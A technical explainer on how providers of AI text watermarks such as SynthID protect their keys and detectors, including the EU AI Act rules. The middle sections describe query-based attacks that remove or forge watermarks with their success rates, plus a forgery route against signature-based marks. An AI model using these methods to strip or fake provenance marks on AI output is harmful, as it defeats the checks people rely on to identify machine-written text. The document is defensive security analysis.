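Google's developer guide *SynthID* describes three ways to handle a trained detector and leaves the choice to each organization. A provider can keep the detector fully private, offer it through an online service without releasing it (semi-private), or let anyone download it (public). For SynthID-Text, the public option conflicts with Google's advice to keep the watermark configuration private, because a detector that runs on someone else's computer has to include that configuration. The public option is reasonable only if forgeries would do little harm, for example if a research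 group uses the watermark to keep its own model's output out of its training data.

Most large providers have chosen the semi-private option. Google's portal for checking content for SynthID watermarks, announced in *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025), and Anthropic's detection service for Claude both keep the detector on the provider's side.

Google's image watermarking system uses separate networks to write and read the mark, so a provider can give a trusted customer only the writing network, as Gowal and colleagues suggest. A symmetric text watermark can't be divided this way.

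Gowal and colleagues also expect detectors to run far more often than generators, because social networks, search engines and companies that collect training data may want to check most of what people share online. A central detection service would have to receive all that text, so large platforms may ask for their own detectors, and each copy would put the key on another company's machines.

### A detection service with its own staff

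An operator who keeps detection in-house can still separate it from generation. The detection service should have its own workload identity, network and administrators. Those administrators should have no access to the inference servers, and the inference staff should have no access to the detector. That way, someone who sabotages the marking code can't also change the detector to hide the damage.

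Suppose a provider has 20 inference replicas, and 50 outside organizations want to check texts. If each organization runs its own detector, the key is in 70 places. If they all send their texts to a detection service with two machines, the key is in 22 places. The service removes the 50 copies that the provider controls least, but the 20 copies on the inference servers remain.

The detection service accepts text from strangers, so the program that receives requests should run as a separate process from the one that holds the key. Otherwise, an over-read like the one in Ollama could expose the key to anyone who can submit text.

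If the operator builds a separate watermark service that returns seeds, the detector can also request seeds from it, so neither the generator nor the detector holds the key. Checking a 200-token passage takes about 200 seeds, and the service would have to handle that extra traffic. This arrangement is an inference from how the schemes work.

### What attackers learn by querying the detector

A detection service can help an attacker even if it never reveals the key. Pang and colleagues tested attacks on a service that returns an exact score for each text. To forge a watermark, the attacker writes with an ordinary model, submits several candidates for each next word, and favors those that raise the score. To remove a watermark, the attacker takes the watermarked model's five most likely tokens at each step and favors those that keep the score low. With γ = 0.5, the chance that at least one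 of the five is red is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B. Exp is a scheme that uses a secret sequence of random numbers to choose the tokens.

| Watermark | Removal succeeds | Queries per token | Forging succeeds | Queries per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 2.42 | 98% | 2.95 |
| Unigram | 96% | 2.66 | 98% | 2.96 |
| Exp | 96% | 1.55 | 85% | 2.89 |

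Removing the watermark hardly affected text quality. For the green list, the median z-score fell to 1.43, while perplexity was 6.17, compared with 6.28 for ordinary watermarked text. Pang and colleagues didn't test SynthID-Text, but the same method should work on any detector that returns a precise score, because the attacker can see whether the last word lowered it.

At 2.95 queries per token, forging a 200-token passage takes about 590 queries. If the service allowed 100 queries a day per account, one forgery would take six days. An attacker with ten accounts could finish in less than a day, so Pang and colleagues recommend limiting queries and verifying users' identities. They also recommend monitoring for unusual behavior. Hundreds of texts that share the same opening and differ only in the last word would be easy to recognize.

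Coarse answers give the attacker less information. Google's detector can report a text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain, using two thresholds set by the operator. Most single-word changes then leave the answer the same. This slows the attack but may not stop it, because an attacker can bring a text close to a threshold and see which changes move it across.

Pang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the score. The noise must be large enough to hide the effect of changing one token, which can alter the z-score by at most

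Δ = (h + 1) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where h is the number of preceding tokens in the hash and T is the length of the text. A changed token can affect its own color and the green lists at the next h positions. With h = 1, γ = 0.5 and T = 200, Δ is about 0.28. The researchers got the best results with noise proportional to 4Δ, or roughly 1.1 in this example.

An attacker could average out ordinary noise by submitting the same text many times. The service therefore computes the noise from the text and a second secret key, so the same text always gets the same noise. In the green-list test, the noise cut the success rate of forging from 98% to 0%, while the detector's accuracy on ordinary texts fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. The noise worked less well against removal, because an attacker who can't read the scores chooses almost at random among the likely words, which is enough to weaken the watermark.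 Pang and colleagues warn that an attacker could change several tokens at once to produce a larger effect, though this would take many more queries.

### A digital signature hidden in the text

A central service also has problems that better security can't solve. Fairoze and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to know whether an AI wrote a summary of their medical record, but doesn't want to send the record to the AI company. They also point out that a court can't simply rely on a provider's own detector if the provider is accused of generating the text.

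Their scheme hides a digital signature in the text. The provider keeps a private signing key and publishes a verification key, along with a random number that everyone uses in the hash functions. In the most compact version they tested, generation works as follows:

1. The model writes a short opening block in the normal way.
2. The server hashes this block and signs the hash with the private key.
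3. It adds error-correcting bits to the signature, which brings the total to 360 bits, and scrambles them with a second hash of the opening block so that they look random.
4. The model proposes the next 16 characters. The server hashes them and keeps them only if the hash gives the next two bits of the signature. Otherwise, the model tries again.
5. The server repeats step 4 until the text contains the whole signature.

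A detector hashes the blocks to recover the bits, unscrambles them, corrects any errors and checks the signature with the public key. This takes about a hundredth of a second if the detector knows where the signature starts. Otherwise it has to try each possible position.

Two random bits match the required pair one time in four, so the server generates about four times as much text as it keeps. It can make the attempts in parallel to save time. Some passages offer almost no choice of words. After "Tyrannosaurus", for example, the next word is nearly always "Rex", whatever its hash. In these cases the server can accept a wrong block and let the detector correct it. The tests allowed up to two such errors.

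The watermark didn't noticeably reduce text quality. GPT-4 Turbo rated 250 answers from each version and gave marked and unmarked text similar average scores. Length is a bigger obstacle. A green-list watermark can be clear after 200 tokens, but one signature takes about 1,000 tokens in the compact version and about 2,000 in a looser one, so most short chatbot answers would end before the signature was complete.

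The signature is also fragile. Changing one letter in the opening block invalidates it. Each later hash also covers all the signature's earlier blocks, so an edit in one block corrupts most of what follows, usually far more than the detector can correct. A long text can contain several signatures, and the watermark survives if one of them is intact. Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark is easy to remove deliberately.

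The protection against forging also has a gap. The signature covers only the opening block, and the hash functions are public. A forger could copy a genuine opening block, work out its signature bits from the genuine text, and continue with different words that hash to the same bits. The detector would accept the result. The proof of security doesn't rule this out, because it covers only texts that share no run of a certain length (16 or 32 characters in the tested versions) with genuine output. A longer opening block would force the forger to copy more genuine text, but they could still change the words after it.

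### Proving that the detector was honest

A provider that keeps a symmetric watermark can still prove that it ran the detector correctly. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the secret behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment to its key, a hash that ties the provider to that key without disclosing it. When someone disputes a text, the provider counts the green tokens and proves that the count is correct for the committed key. A court can check the proof and calculate the z-score itself.

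The operator has to change the watermark to use PVMark. Ordinary random-number code and vocabulary shuffling are slow to prove, so PVMark replaces them with hash functions designed for such proofs. The generator and detector both need the new code, and the proofs don't work for text watermarked the old way.

| | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | about 16 seconds | about 30 seconds |
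| SynthID-Text | about 32 seconds | about 175 seconds |

These times include setup and proving in the fastest version. Checking a proof took no more than two seconds in any version. At 175 seconds per text, one machine could produce nearly 500 proofs a day, which is enough for legal disputes but not for checking everything on a social network.

The proof reveals the exact number of green tokens, which an attacker needs to forge a watermark by querying the detector. At 16 seconds per proof, the 590 queries needed for a 200-token forgery would take about 2.6 hours. Adding noise to the count would defeat the purpose of an exact proof, so a provider should issue proofs only in real disputes.

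The commitment prevents a provider from denying that it generated a harmful text by running the detector with a different key. It doesn't show that the inference servers use the committed key. An auditor can test this by requesting text through an ordinary account and asking the provider to prove that it is marked. PVMark also doesn't solve the privacy problem, since the provider has to see the text to produce the proof.

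### An auditor without the key

*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) leaves the provider's watermark unchanged and trains an outside auditor to recognize it. The provider gives the auditor an account that can switch the watermark on and off, but does not share the key.

The auditor uses this account to collect watermarked and unwatermarked continuations of 6,000 text samples, and trains a small language model to tell them apart. To check a suspicious text, the auditor has the provider's model continue the text's first 50 tokens 16 times with the watermark and 16 times without, then uses several statistical measures to see which group the text resembles more. Generating the comparison texts takes about six seconds, and the auditor's own calculations take less than two.

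On news text from Llama-3.1-8B, the method recognized 98% of green-list texts and correctly cleared 98% of unmarked ones. It did worse on SynthID-Text, which changes the model's output less, recognizing 86.5% of marked texts and clearing 93% of unmarked ones. On a second dataset, which the auditor hadn't trained on, it recognized 87.5% but cleared only 78.5%.

A false-alarm rate of 21.5% is far too high to justify accusing anyone. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 are marked. At these rates, the method would flag about 88 marked texts and 194 unmarked ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged texts would be unmarked. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms but miss more marked texts. The method is better suited to auditing a provider's output in bulk, where errors on single texts matter less.

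The auditor's account also gives attackers a new way to bypass the watermark. Someone who stole its login could generate unmarked text, or collect matching samples with and without the watermark, which are ideal for learning to forge it. The provider should limit the account's use and log each request that turns the watermark off.

### What a compromised generator can still do

A compromised generating program can forge under all these arrangements, because it holds whatever secret makes the mark.

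| Arrangement | Secret in the generator | What the checking side holds |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded detector | Watermark key | Watermark key in every copy |
| Detection service | Watermark key | Watermark key on the provider's machines; users get only answers |
| Signature in the text | Private signing key | Only public information |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Watermark key | Watermark key where the provider makes the proof; public information where others check it |
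| Auditor without the key | Watermark key | A trained model and an account that can switch off the watermark |

If someone steals the key from an inference server and uses it to watermark a false text, a zero-knowledge proof will correctly confirm that the text contains the provider's watermark. The hidden signature has the same problem, since a signature made with a stolen key is valid. Revoking the public key would also cast doubt on older genuine text, as retiring a leaked watermark key does.

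The signature scheme makes it easier to keep the secret out of the generator. A green-list server needs a new seed for every token, but this scheme needs only one signature for about every 1,000 tokens. At Gemma 7B's speed of 64 tokens a second, a single stream would need a signature at most once every 16 seconds or so. A hardware security module could handle many streams at that rate. However, an intruder in the inference server could still request signatures for false text while they had access.

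### European rules on detection

European law gives providers a reason to make detection widely available. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires them to mark AI output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

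The article doesn't mention watermark keys or require providers to release a downloadable detector. Under the first draft of the code of practice on marking, which the European Commission published in December 2025, signatories would offer a free way to check content, through either an online interface or a publicly available detector. For a symmetric watermark, only the online interface keeps the key private. Signatories have to check whether the final code still lets them choose it.

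A free public detection service is also open to attackers, so the provider needs query limits, coarse answers or noise in the results from the start. These measures can conflict with the aim of the law. A journalist checking a large archive may hit the same query limit as a forger, and requiring identification may discourage people who want to check a text anonymously.

The requirement for interoperability could put more keys at risk. If ten providers used symmetric watermarks, a single program that detected them all would need ten keys, and one break-in would expose every provider's key. A safer design would forward each text to the providers' own detection services and collect the results. Each provider would keep its own key, but all ten would see the text.

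A regulator could also ask for a key to test a provider's claims. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information such as trade secrets, to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. These duties would cover a watermark key that counts as a trade secret, but the regulator's copy could still leak. The provider can instead offer access to its detection service or a zero-knowledge proof, either of which lets the regulator check the watermark without holding the key.
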